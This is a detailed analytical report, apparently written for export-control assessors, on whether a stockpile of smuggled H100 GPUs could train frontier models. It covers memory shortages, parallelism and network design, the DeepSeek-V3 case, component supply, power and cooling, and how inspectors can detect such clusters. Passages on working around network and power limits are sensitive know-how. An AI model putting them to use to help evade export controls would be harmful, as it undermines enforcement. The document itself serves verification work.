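Server memory and drives are ordinary commercial goods, but they became scarce and expensive in 2026. Manufacturers had shifted production of DRAM, the type of chip used in both server memory and HBM, towards AI data centres, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). @IT's *サーバ更改への影響は避けられない？* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that the contract price of a 64 GB server module rose from $450 in late 2025 to more than $900 in early 2026. In the third quarter, DRAM revenue was up 369% from a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about four and a half times as high as a year earlier.

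These prices matter most to an owner of loose GPUs, since complete servers usually come with memory installed. ITLDC's *Server RAM and SSD Prices* (2026), a blog post by a hosting company, says that 64 GB modules of the current type, DDR5, cost 2.5 to 3 times as much in late August as in January. At 2.5 to 3 times the $450 contract price, each module would cost $1,125 to $1,350, and all 65,536 would cost $74 to $88 million. Buying 2,048 complete servers would cost about $510 million at the Supermicro price of $31,000 per GPU. Memory would therefore be a substantial expense for the owner of loose GPUs, but it wouldn't decide whether they could build the cluster. Complete servers have become more expensive too. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reports that manufacturers have raised prices months after customers signed contracts.

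Small buyers pay more. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, found 512 GB on sale for $23,811, up from $4,200 before the shortage. At that price, 2 TB would cost about $95,000 per server.

Supply may be a bigger problem than price for a buyer without a long-term contract. The research firm TrendForce expected total shipments to grow in the last quarter of 2026, with price ceilings in long-term agreements covering nearly half of purchases, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). But industry sources told Han that supply from the leading manufacturers would shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters (*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, 2026). These could both be right if manufacturers are producing more but reserving so much for their largest customers that less is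 left for everyone else. A buyer in China can also get DDR5 chips from domestic manufacturers.

The memory shortage is unlikely to ease soon. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise more slowly through 2027 but not to fall, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Its quarterly ranges together imply an increase of 8 to 31% over the year. TrendForce also expected prices for the drives that hold checkpoints to rise faster in late 2026 and said that customers had already reserved most of the new supply, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*. However, a training cluster can get by with few drives, and a buyer short of server memory can leave some of the slots empty. The shortage makes offloading more expensive, but it hardly affects a large cluster that keeps its model in HBM.

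### When memory limits the model

A cluster's memory grows in proportion to its number of GPUs, but the best model size grows only with about the square root of its compute, so a larger cluster has more memory to spare. The table compares memory with model size for H100s that train without interruption for two years at 40% utilisation. The last column extends Meta's results for dense models.

| H100s in one group | HBM | Largest model at 16 bytes per parameter, without activations | Compute in two years | Best model size for that compute |
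|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.64 TB | 40 billion | 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP | about 33 billion |
| 16 | 1.28 TB | 80 billion | 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP | about 46 billion |
| 128 | 10.2 TB | 640 billion | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | about 120 billion |
| 16,384 | 1,311 TB | 82 trillion | 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP | about 1.2 trillion |

A single server is close to its memory limit once activations are included. For a group of 16 training a dense model on its own, training time would limit the model's size before memory did, although a mixture-of-experts model could exceed the group's memory much sooner.

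Memory becomes a serious constraint when isolated groups of chips train one model together. Adding groups adds compute, but if each group has to hold a complete copy of the model, the largest possible model stays the same size. Three groups of 16 H100s would together have 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP over two years, enough for a model of nearly 80 billion parameters, which would fill each group's HBM even without counting activations. More groups could only train the same model on more text, with diminishing returns. Rahman models 34 groups of 16 GH200s, an Nvidia chip with up to 144 GB of HBM. Each group can hold 160 billion parameters. At 10^25 FLOP, they would train on seven times the ideal amount of text for a model of that size, which he estimates wastes about 37% of the compute.

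Older chips ease the memory constraint because they have more memory relative to their computing power. Fifty A100s with 80 GB each have about the same computing power as 16 H100s but more than three times the memory. Rahman calculates that the A100s could hold a model with 250 billion parameters, so he recommends limiting a group's memory as well as its computing power.

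## Check the network: whether the servers can train as one machine

The servers can pool the memory of 16,384 GPUs only if they exchange data nearly as fast as the GPUs use it. The required speed depends on how the operator splits the model, because each way of splitting it creates a different amount of traffic. A network too slow for one training job may therefore be fast enough for another.

### Four ways to split a model

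Meta split the training of Llama 3.1 405B in three ways at once. Tensor parallelism divided matrices among the GPUs within a server, pipeline parallelism divided the model's layers among servers, and data parallelism divided the text among groups of servers that each held the whole model. Developers of mixture-of-experts models often add expert parallelism, which places the experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold its assigned experts.

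Tensor parallelism created the most traffic in Meta's run. In its usual form, the GPUs combine their partial results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Each of Meta's groups processed 131,072 tokens per step, and every layer produced 16,384 numbers of two bytes for each token. One combined result is therefore

131,072 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.3 GB

To combine it among eight GPUs, each GPU sends 1.75 times that amount. A server held about eight of the 126 layers, so each GPU sent roughly 240 GB per step. NVLink's 900 GB/s counts both directions, so a GPU can send 450 GB/s and needs about half a second for this traffic in a step that lasts a little over six seconds. A 400 Gbit/s network card carries only 50 GB/s and would need almost five seconds. The GPUs would be idle for much of that time because they can't start the next calculation until the combined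 result arrives. Operators therefore keep tensor parallelism within NVLink's reach, which for an H100 normally means one server.

Pipeline parallelism creates far less traffic because a server passes on only the output of its last layer. That is 4.3 GB per step in the forward pass and the same in the backward pass, or about 1 GB in total for each of the eight GPUs. Meta's servers sent somewhat more because each held several separate blocks of layers to reduce the time spent waiting for work.

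In data parallelism, the groups combine their gradients once per step. The 16-bit gradients for 405 billion parameters total 810 GB. Meta split them across the 128 GPUs of a group, so each GPU held 6.3 GB and sent about twice that, once to add up the gradients and once to distribute the result. A GPU can also send the gradients of one layer while it calculates those of the next. Data parallelism therefore tolerates slow links much better.

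Expert parallelism can create almost as much traffic as tensor parallelism, and much of it has to cross the cluster network. In DeepSeek-V3, each token travels to its experts and back in almost every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. The published token counts and data formats imply that each GPU sent up to 300 GB over the network in each 20-second training step.

| Kind of parallelism | What the GPUs exchange | How often | Average sent by each GPU |
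|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor (Llama 3.1 405B) | Partial results within a layer | Four times per layer | 38 GB/s |
| Expert (DeepSeek-V3) | Tokens and the experts' outputs | Out and back in almost every layer, in both passes | Up to 15 GB/s |
| Data (Llama 3.1 405B) | Gradients | Once per step | 2 GB/s |
| Pipeline (Llama 3.1 405B) | Output of a server's last layer | Whenever text moves from one server to the next | About 0.2 GB/s |

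### How fast the links must be

The time a network takes to send the 810 GB gradient is a convenient measure of its speed. In the next table, the middle column gives the time to send one copy through a single server's connection. The last column gives the time under Meta's layout, in which 16 servers share each copy and each server sends its sixteenth twice.

| Connection of each server | One copy through one server | Combining gradients, 16 servers per copy |
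|---|---|---|
| 3.2 Tbit/s (eight cards of 400 Gbit/s) | 2 s | 0.25 s |
| 400 Gbit/s (one card) | 16 s | 2 s |
| 100 Gbit/s | 65 s | 8 s |
| 25 Gbit/s (a common card in ordinary servers) | 259 s | 32 s |
| 100 Mbit/s (a slow internet connection) | 18 hours | 2.2 hours |

How much this communication time slows training depends on how much of it overlaps with computation. The backward pass takes about two thirds of a step, or four seconds in Meta's run, and the GPUs can send gradients during most of it. At 400 Gbit/s per server, the two seconds of traffic could overlap almost completely with computation. At 25 Gbit/s, the traffic would take longer than the computation, and each step would last at least 35 seconds, including pipeline traffic. The stockpile's two-year ceiling would then fall from 4.1 × 10^26 to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at best, which is still nearly twice the compute used to train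 Llama 3.1 405B.

Dividing the weights among groups, as ZeRO allows, saves memory but adds traffic. Meta limited the added traffic by letting each GPU keep its weights between the forward and backward passes, so it didn't have to collect them twice. In a simpler setup without tensor or pipeline parallelism, every server would collect all the weights for each pass and then send out its gradients, transferring 810 GB three times per step. Even at 3.2 Tbit/s this takes six seconds, about as long as the computation, and at 25 Gbit/s it takes 13 minutes. An operator with a weak network therefore needs engineers who know how to divide a training job across the servers.

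These times assume that data flows at full speed with no congestion, so real jobs may need faster links. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) recorded a training run of Llama 70B on 128 GPUs, each with a 200 Gbit/s connection, and modelled how long it would take on other networks. Halving the bandwidth to 100 Gbit/s roughly doubled the time per step, and raising it beyond 800 Gbit/s helped little. The paper also reports a slowdown of nearly 30 times at 20 Gbit/s, presumably compared with a network much faster than 200 Gbit/s, because in its model a tenfold cut in bandwidth can slow a job at most tenfold.

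Llama 70B appears more sensitive to slow links than the calculation for Meta's run suggests, partly because Bonato and colleagues' simulation replays the recorded job exactly. An operator with slow links would change the layout, for example by having each group process more text before the groups exchange gradients. This works only up to a point, because the model learns less per token from very large batches. However, the simulation also leaves out congestion, which makes its results optimistic for any given layout.

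They found that bandwidth had almost no effect on Grok-1, xAI's mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, on 4,096 GPUs. But DeepSeek's engineers found that communication took about as long as computation when training DeepSeek-V3. The difference is probably due to the size of the experts. Grok-1 has eight large experts per layer, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has 256 small ones, which do less arithmetic for each token they receive. An assessor therefore can't infer a job's network needs just from knowing that the model is a mixture of experts.

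Delay, or latency, matters much less than bandwidth within one building. Good cluster networks deliver a message in 1 to 50 millionths of a second, and differences in that range hardly changed the time per step for either model. A delay of one thousandth of a second, about what 200 km of fibre adds, increased Grok-1's step time on 4,096 GPUs from about 11 seconds to about 31. On 16 GPUs, the same delay added less than 0.3% to the step time.

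Large jobs can still span several buildings if the work is divided to suit the distances between GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this. Latency was seven times higher between racks in the same zone than between two GPUs in the same rack, 15 times higher between zones and 30 times higher between buildings. Meta kept each copy of the model within one zone or building, so that only data parallelism used the longest links.

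### InfiniBand or Ethernet

A training cluster needs fast links and a way to move data without each server's processors handling every message. Clusters do this with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card move data straight from one server's memory to another's, as *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains. InfiniBand has RDMA built in, and Ethernet networks can use it through RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE).

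InfiniBand is a little faster than RoCE and easier to get working well. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that, in DeepSeek's tests, a small message between servers on different switches took 3.7 millionths of a second over InfiniBand and 5.6 over RoCE. They prefer InfiniBand for training, but say it costs significantly more and its switches typically have 64 ports, compared with 128 for Ethernet switches.

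Ethernet's greater weakness is congestion. Training produces a small number of very large data streams, and the usual method of assigning streams to paths often puts several on the same cable while other cables sit idle. Meta dealt with this by splitting the traffic between each pair of GPUs into 16 streams and using switches with large buffers. It trained Llama 3.1 405B on Ethernet and the smaller Llama 3 models on InfiniBand, and found the two networks equivalent for these jobs after tuning. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a supercomputer among the world's 100 fastest that trains language models on a fully open Ethernet network. An owner who can't get InfiniBand can therefore use Ethernet, but will need people who can tune it.

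### Counting switches, cables and transceivers

If every GPU has its own network card, the network must join 16,384 connections. A switch with 64 ports can link only 64 of them, so large networks stack switches in layers. In a full network, every layer below the top has as much capacity going up as going down towards the servers. Two layers of 64-port switches can join up to 2,048 GPUs this way, and three layers can join up to 65,536.

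For 16,384 GPUs, a full three-layer network needs 512 switches in the bottom layer, each with 32 ports facing the servers and 32 facing up. The middle layer needs another 512, and the top layer needs only 256 because all of its ports face down, for a total of 1,280 switches. There are 16,384 links between the servers and the bottom layer and the same number between each pair of adjacent layers, or 49,152 in total. Each fibre link needs two transceivers, so the network could use up to 98,304. The real number is usually lower because short links can use copper cable.

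Engineers can use fewer parts by giving the upper layers of the network less capacity than the lower ones, which is called oversubscription. Meta did this in the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B. Its network joined 3,072 GPUs at full capacity in each of eight pods, but the links between pods had only a seventh of that capacity. A job on 16,384 GPUs has to span at least six pods. Even if all the gradient traffic had crossed the top layer, combining the gradients would have taken about 1.8 seconds instead of 0.25, short enough to finish while the GPUs were still computing.

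Salpekar and colleagues report that the newer network for 100,000 GPUs has a ratio of 1:2.8 between zones and between buildings. Meta may have wanted more capacity because its newer mixture-of-experts models send more data.

DeepSeek found a design that saves even more. Each of its servers has eight GPUs and eight network cards, and each card connects to a separate two-layer network, or plane. To reach a different plane, a GPU first passes its data over NVLink to another GPU in the same server. Each plane can join 2,048 cards, one from each server, so the eight planes can serve 2,048 servers, the number in the running example. Zhao and colleagues count 768 switches and 16,384 links for a network of this size, excluding the cables to the servers, which add another 16,384.

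| Network for 2,048 servers | Switches | Links | Transceivers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full three-layer network, 64 ports | 1,280 | 49,152 | 98,304 |
| Same, top layer at 1:2.8 | about 1,120 | about 38,600 | about 77,200 |
| Same, top layer at 1:7 | about 1,060 | about 35,100 | about 70,200 |
| Eight separate planes, 64 ports | 768 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| Eight separate planes, 128 ports | 384 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
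| One plane, one card per server | 96 | 4,096 | 8,192 |

Removing switches from only the top layer saves relatively few, but it leaves unused ports in the middle layer, so a careful designer could remove some middle-layer switches too.

The last row matters most to an inspector. With a single 400 Gbit/s card per server, the stockpile could in principle train a dense model in Meta's layout with little loss of speed, using a thirteenth of the switches in a full network. Bonato and colleagues' result for Llama 70B suggests that the loss may be larger in practice, and such a network would be poorly suited to a model like DeepSeek-V3. Still, an inspector who finds only 100 switches can't conclude that the servers are unable to work together. A better test is to have all the GPUs exchange data at once and measure the speed. For comparison, each GPU sustained more than 40 GB/s in DeepSeek's tests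 on 16 to 128 GPUs.

A network of this kind costs much less than the servers. Zhao and colleagues estimate $4,390 per GPU for eight planes and $7,500 for a full three-layer network, which comes to $72 million and $123 million for the stockpile. The servers would cost about $510 million at the Supermicro price, so the network would add 14 to 24%. Bonato and colleagues cite a similar figure, with the network making up roughly 20% of the cost of training the largest models. An owner who has to buy through intermediaries would probably pay more.

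Installing it also takes time. If a technician needs ten minutes to lay, clean and test each link, 32,768 links take about 5,500 hours of work, or seven weeks for a team of 20. Finding the faulty and slow links afterwards could take longer. Even well-run networks have problems, and *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that these slow 40 to 50% of large training jobs, by 15 to 35% on average.

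### DeepSeek-V3 as a test of restricted bandwidth

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. The October 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips, so Nvidia made versions with the same processing power but slower connections, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. Nvidia turned A100s into A800s by blowing fuses on finished chips, and slightly re-engineered the H100 to make the H800. The government blocked both in October 2023, but by then China had legally bought large numbers of them.

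The H800's NVLink runs at 400 GB/s, compared with 900 on the H100. That gives 200 GB/s in each direction, of which DeepSeek could use about 160. Each of its servers had eight 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand cards, one per GPU, to make up for some of the loss. Each card delivered about 40 GB/s in practice, so NVLink was about four times as fast as the network, compared with a nominal nine times on an H100.

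DeepSeek's engineers changed the layout of the job, the model and the software to suit these speeds. They trained without tensor parallelism because NVLink was too slow for it. Instead, they divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. This made communication take about as long as computation. To overlap the two, they designed a scheduling method called DualPipe, which feeds text into the pipeline from both ends. While a GPU computes for one portion of text, it sends and receives data for another. DualPipe requires two copies of the parameters, but each GPU holds so few experts that the second copy takes little extra memory.

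Each token goes to eight of DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts, which could be on eight different servers. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right GPUs there, so the limit halves the worst-case network traffic. Sending tokens in 8-bit instead of 16-bit form halved the outgoing traffic again, although the experts' results still came back in 16 bits.

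All this required detailed control of the GPU. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processor units on each H800 to manage communication, and wrote some instructions in a low-level language to keep that work from interfering with the computation.

The run succeeded. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, including 2.664 million for the main phase, which 2,048 GPUs finished in less than two months. At the same efficiency, the running example's 16,384 H100s would need about a week. Zhao and colleagues put utilisation at 39 to 44% of the 16-bit peak, depending on how they count one part of the calculation. This isn't directly comparable with Meta's 38 to 43%, because DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit form. Measured against the higher 8-bit peak, DeepSeek's utilisation would be roughly half as high.

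Some analysts doubted that DeepSeek had trained V3 only on H800s, since admitting to using H100s would have meant admitting to a breach of American law. CSIS considers DeepSeek's claim credible and cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who argued that many of the model's unusual features make sense mainly on chips with slow connections. CSIS also mentions an estimate that DeepSeek owned at least 10,000 H100s as well, but it could have owned them without using them to train V3.

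DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that skilled engineers can work around slow NVLink, but weaker evidence that they can work around a weak network between servers, because DeepSeek had 3.2 Tbit/s per server, as much as a legitimate H100 cluster. Smuggled H100s would have full-speed NVLink inside each server but perhaps a poor network between servers. Their owner could still use tensor parallelism and train a dense model, but would find it difficult to train a model with many small experts.

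The case also doesn't show how well the design works at larger scale. DeepSeek's eight planes could have served 16,384 GPUs, but the company installed just over 2,000 because of what Zhao and colleagues call "policy and regulatory constraints". On 2,048 GPUs, the model trained as fast as it did on a conventional network, at about 273 billion tokens a day on either network.

The redesign did not remove the underlying limits either. Zhao and colleagues ask chip makers to combine NVLink and the cluster network into one system, and to add a separate communication processor to free the GPU's own units for computing. They also want network cards that can use several planes at once, and Ethernet switches that steer traffic away from congested paths. They report that InfiniBand and NVLink connections both drop out intermittently, which can make a job fail.

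### Who makes the parts

The parts differ in how easily a buyer in China can replace an American supplier. InfiniBand is the most restrictive choice because Nvidia makes nearly all the current switches and cards. Ethernet switches come from many companies. Meta used switches from the American company Arista alongside its own open design, and Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei, H3C and Ruijie also sell data-centre switches. The fastest models often contain switching chips from the American company Broadcom, so a Chinese company's switch may still depend on American supply.

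Transceivers are the least likely bottleneck, even though a cluster needs tens of thousands of them, because a buyer in China can get them from a large domestic industry. The Chinese companies InnoLight and Eoptolink are among the world's largest makers and supply American data centres, although some of the chips inside their modules are American.

Network cards are probably the hardest part to replace. Few companies make cards that support RDMA at 400 Gbit/s, and most of those companies are American. Complete servers usually come with the cards, but an owner of loose GPUs would have to find up to 16,384 of them, or accept one slower card per server and a smaller choice of models.

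The export rules for networking equipment are less clear than those for accelerators. The 2022 limit on connection speed, which CSIS describes, applied to the accelerator's own links, not to a cluster's switches. The same package also restricted various other American components if the exporter knew they were for a supercomputer in China. Otherwise, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the product and the buyer, and sales to a company on the Entity List need one for almost anything American. An analyst therefore has to check each model of switch and card. These rules are also harder to enforce than those for GPUs, because ordinary data centres buy the same switches and transceivers in large numbers.

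Chinese suppliers may close the remaining gaps. CSIS reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the semiconductor industry by 2028. That target covers chips in general and doesn't show how many switches or network cards these companies can deliver today.

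### Which owners the network would stop

A large Chinese cloud provider already has networks and engineers, so connecting the servers is a matter of cost and delay. *TrainMover*, a paper co-written by Alibaba engineers, covers how to keep jobs running on more than a thousand GPUs. If smuggled servers reached a company like this, an assessor should assume it could connect them within months.

A specialised AI company could do the same if it had built clusters before. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, owned more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022 and had spent about $180 million on two data centres, according to CSIS. DeepSeek relied on that experience to adapt to the H800, so a buyer of smuggled chips without similar experience might not succeed.

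Small clusters are easy to network. A buyer with 32 servers, or 256 GPUs, needs 12 switches with 64 ports each, plus 512 links, for a full two-layer network. Eight servers can share a single switch. The small number of GPUs still limits these owners, however well they connect them.

The network is a barrier for a newcomer with thousands of GPUs but no experienced network engineers. The industrial buyer in Epoch AI's list and the developers of new data centres in western China might be in this position, unless they hired a team or handed the servers to a company that had one. A newcomer could buy the switches, but a badly tuned network could leave most of the GPUs idle. The newcomer could still divide the stockpile into clusters of a few hundred GPUs and train smaller models.

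Owners whose servers are scattered across many sites would need training methods that exchange data much less often. Ordinary internet connections are thousands of times slower than a cluster network, and adding switches can't solve that problem.

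## Check power and cooling: whether a site can run the stockpile

The owner also needs a building that can supply enough electricity and remove the heat. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so a site that draws more power needs more cooling. The running example needs about 25 MW, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. Few buildings have a supply that large, so power is an obstacle for the owner and a source of evidence for an inspector.

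### The power budget

An H100 module draws up to 700 watts, so the eight in Nvidia's DGX H100 server draw up to 5.6 kW. Nvidia rates the whole server at up to 10.2 kW, nearly twice as much. CPUs, memory, NVLink switches, network cards and fans use most of the difference.

| What the total includes | Calculation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone | 16,384 × 700 W | 11.5 MW |
| Complete servers | 2,048 × 10.2 kW | 20.9 MW |
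| Servers, switches and storage | Rough allowance of 1.4 MW added | 22.3 MW |
| Everything, with cooling | 11% added | 24.8 MW |

The 11% for cooling comes from a Meta site described in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026). Planners there set aside 300 kW for cooling and other mechanical systems for every 2.7 MW of computing equipment, though cooling briefly needed more than that in summer. Transformers and backup batteries also lose a few per cent, but the components rarely all peak at once, so 25 MW is a reasonable estimate for a well-designed site. If cooling and losses added 50%, as they might in an older building, the total would be about 33 MW.

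Electricity is cheap compared with the hardware. Drawing 25 MW for two years would use 438 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $35 million at 8 cents each, while the servers cost $510 million. It is harder to get a large enough connection and distribute the power inside the building. Many ordinary data centres were built for 5 to 10 kW per rack, which is no more than one H100 server needs. Each of Meta's distribution panels can supply up to 197.5 kW, enough for 19 such servers, so the stockpile would need 108 panels of that size, which an inspector can count.

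Blackwell GPUs each draw more power but do more computation per watt. Meta's site has about 83,000 GB200 GPUs and a nominal 150 MW, or 1.8 kW per GPU. The 150 MW appears to exclude cooling, because Meta used to assume 2.5 MW of computing equipment per main switchboard, and the site has 60 of them, which gives exactly 150 MW. Cooling raises the total to about 2 kW per GPU.

| Power per GPU | H100 in an eight-GPU server | B200 in an eight-GPU server | GB200 in a rack of 72 |
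|---|---|---|---|
| GPU alone, at most | 0.7 kW | 1.0 kW | 1.2 kW |
| With its share of the server or rack | 1.3 kW | 1.8 kW | 1.7 kW |
| With network, storage and cooling | 1.5 kW | 2.1 kW | 2.0 kW |
| The same, per H100-equivalent | 1.5 kW | 0.8 kW | 0.8 kW |
| Cooling at the chip | Air | Air or liquid | Liquid |

A Blackwell stockpile with the computing capacity of 16,384 H100s would therefore need only about 13 MW. This fits Ardestani and colleagues' finding that the GB200 delivers twice the H100's performance per watt. An inspector who knows a site's power but not which chips it uses could misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of two.

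Liquid-cooled racks can run in a building designed for air cooling. Meta installed its GB200 racks in a traditional air-cooled data centre with no chilled water, placing two cooling racks beside each compute rack to pass heat from the liquid to the air in the room. The cooling racks take up floor space, and the building still has to get rid of the heat. Cooling the H100 stockpile with air that warms by 15°C as it passes through the servers would require more than 1,100 cubic metres of air a second.

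### What a smaller supply would cost the owner

A site with too little power can still run part of the stockpile. With 12.5 MW, the owner could run half the servers and reach about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in two years, five times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

Lowering every GPU's power limit usually works better than switching some off, because a chip's last few watts add little speed. For the GB200, Ardestani and colleagues found that a limit of about 80% of the maximum gave the most total computing power from a fixed supply of electricity. Memory bandwidth stayed the same when they reduced the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts, but fell by 15% at 800. The best limit for an H100 will differ, but the same reasoning applies.

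Every GPU in a training job has to run at the same power limit, because faster GPUs must wait for the slowest ones. An assessor should therefore look for the weakest electrical panel or the hottest room, as well as checking the total power supply.

### Thousands of GPUs rise and fall together

A site with enough power on average may still struggle with rapid changes in demand. All the GPUs in a training job compute at the same time and often wait together. While training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta saw power use across the data centre swing suddenly by tens of megawatts. This happened when the GPUs paused for a checkpoint or for data from each other, and when a whole job started or stopped. Meta expected the problem to continue with larger models.

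*EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw falls by 80% within milliseconds when it stops computing to communicate. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing in power for 100,000 H100s at 66.7 MW, including losses in the power supply. It also cites measurements of swings that repeat as often as every second or as rarely as every few tens of seconds. In proportion, the running example would swing by 11 MW, more than 40% of its total demand. With Meta's layout, this could happen at every step, about once every six seconds.

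That is close to the worst case, because the calculation assumes GPUs fall to near-idle power whenever they exchange gradients. Engineers can also reduce the swings by overlapping communication with computation, as Meta and DeepSeek did, but this doesn't help when a job crashes and all the GPUs stop at once.

The danger to the grid comes from resonance. Power grids have natural frequencies of oscillation, and a load that pulses at one of them can amplify the oscillation. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) simulates this effect on two North American grids, for both training and the later fine-tuning of models. Oscillations can travel far. In 2019, a steam turbine in Florida caused a 200 MW oscillation that repeated every four seconds and was still 50 MW when it reached New England.

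A large grid could probably absorb the running example's 11 MW, which is small compared with the sites that researchers mainly worry about. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) warns that fast power swings put thermal and electrical stress on transformers and power electronics, but it concerns campuses of 300 MW to 10 GW. Even 11 MW could be a serious problem on a weak rural line, or for a site that runs on its own generators. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) describes how sudden changes in load can twist a generator's shaft back and forth at its natural frequency and damage it.

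*EasyRider* and the active-filter paper both propose power supplies that smooth the load, and *EasyRider*'s design spreads a sudden drop over tens of seconds. Ardestani and colleagues smooth the load in software, which requires no new equipment. Such programs typically give waiting GPUs unneeded arithmetic to do, which uses some extra electricity. A competent operator can therefore manage swings of 11 MW, but an inexperienced one might not notice them until a breaker trips.

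### Transformers, backup power and cooling plant

The owner also needs heavy equipment that doesn't come with the servers. A 25 MW site typically has one or two large transformers that reduce the grid's voltage, and about ten smaller ones that feed its main switchboards. Since the early 2020s, American and European buyers have often waited two years or more for a large transformer, and many months for switchgear, big generators and chillers. China has a large transformer industry, and buyers there usually wait a year or less. An owner who builds on an empty site could lose much of a two-year pause before training begins, but one who takes over a building with a 25 MW connection avoids most of the delay.

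A transformer failure can also cause a site's longest interruption. If the only main transformer fails and the owner has no spare, training stops until a replacement arrives, which could take months. Losing one of nine switchboards would shut down only about 230 servers, and the operator could reconfigure the job to run on the remaining 89%.

Backup power matters less for training than for a data centre that serves customers. Batteries normally carry the load for a few minutes until diesel generators start. Without this backup, a power cut stops the run, but the operator can resume from the last checkpoint when power returns. With checkpoints as frequent as Lablup's, each cut destroys a little over an hour of work on average. An owner with a reliable grid connection could do without generators, so their absence isn't evidence that a site can't be used for training.

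Cooling is harder to do without. If it stops completely, a room full of 10 kW servers overheats within minutes. The GPUs slow down to prevent damage, then shut off. Partial failures are easier to miss because the job continues at a lower speed. Even in Meta's well-run data centre, midday heat reduced training speed by 1 to 2%.

The best on-site test is to run every server at full load for several hours on a hot day. The inspector should measure power at the distribution panels, because Ardestani and colleagues found that the meters in server racks consistently read too high.

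### When a buyer's sites are too small for its purchases

An inspector can also use the power budget without visiting a site, by comparing the power a buyer's chips would need with what its data centres can supply. US officials made this comparison for OBON, a Thai company that Bloomberg had identified as the unnamed Southeast Asian buyer in the Supermicro case. *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that the officials argued OBON lacked the roughly 100 MW its purchases needed, and that they pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers.

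The officials' figure is plausible and may even be low. The 80,000 GPUs in Epoch AI's estimate, half of them B200s and the rest presumably H100s or H200s, would need about 120 MW for the servers alone and about 145 MW for the full sites. OBON bought them over two years, though, so it wouldn't have needed all that power at the start.

When OBON's name emerged in May 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson said the company expects strict compliance from its partners at every level and would keep working with the government on enforcement, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. The statement does not address whether anyone had compared OBON's orders with its power supply. Quartz (2026) noted at the time that the indictment doesn't name OBON and that US authorities had not publicly accused it of wrongdoing.

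A power shortfall means the chips can't all be running at the buyer's known sites, but it doesn't show where they are. The buyer may be renting space in someone else's data centre, or storing the chips, which use no power in storage, until its own opens. Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* reports that Nvidia later said it had found missing hardware in additional warehouses, but declined to say how many chips were there. A shortfall is therefore a good reason to ask a buyer for leases, electricity contracts and a tour, ideally before the seller ships anything.

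The US Commerce Department's new rule of November 2026 gives sellers more reason to ask about a data centre, because it ties some export licences to what suppliers know about the site's computing capacity and customers, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The capacity threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's computing power. About 760 H100s would reach it, and they would need a little over 1 MW.

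### What grid records, satellites and heat can show

A 25 MW site leaves traces that outsiders can find. The utility has to know about a load that size, and its records would show high consumption day and night. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using a data centre's energy use to estimate how much computation it has performed. For the H100 stockpile at 40% utilisation, each kilowatt-hour corresponds to about 9 × 10^17 FLOP. An accurate estimate requires the inspector to know which chips the site has and how they are used, because the same energy could mean twice as much computation on Blackwell GPUs and almost none if the servers sat idle with the cooling on.

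Energy records alone don't identify a training cluster, since a factory or a cryptocurrency mine can also use 25 MW. Rapid, regular swings in power draw would be more distinctive, but ordinary meters would miss them because they record averages over 15 minutes or an hour.

Satellite images can help tell these cases apart. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial satellites can distinguish objects less than a metre across, which is enough to spot specialised cooling units and equipment deliveries. They consider infrared images particularly promising because the heat is hard to mask. A 25 MW site covering one hectare would give off 2,500 watts per square metre, more than twice the strength of midday sunlight. However, much of that heat leaves as warm air, which satellites detect less easily than a hot surface.

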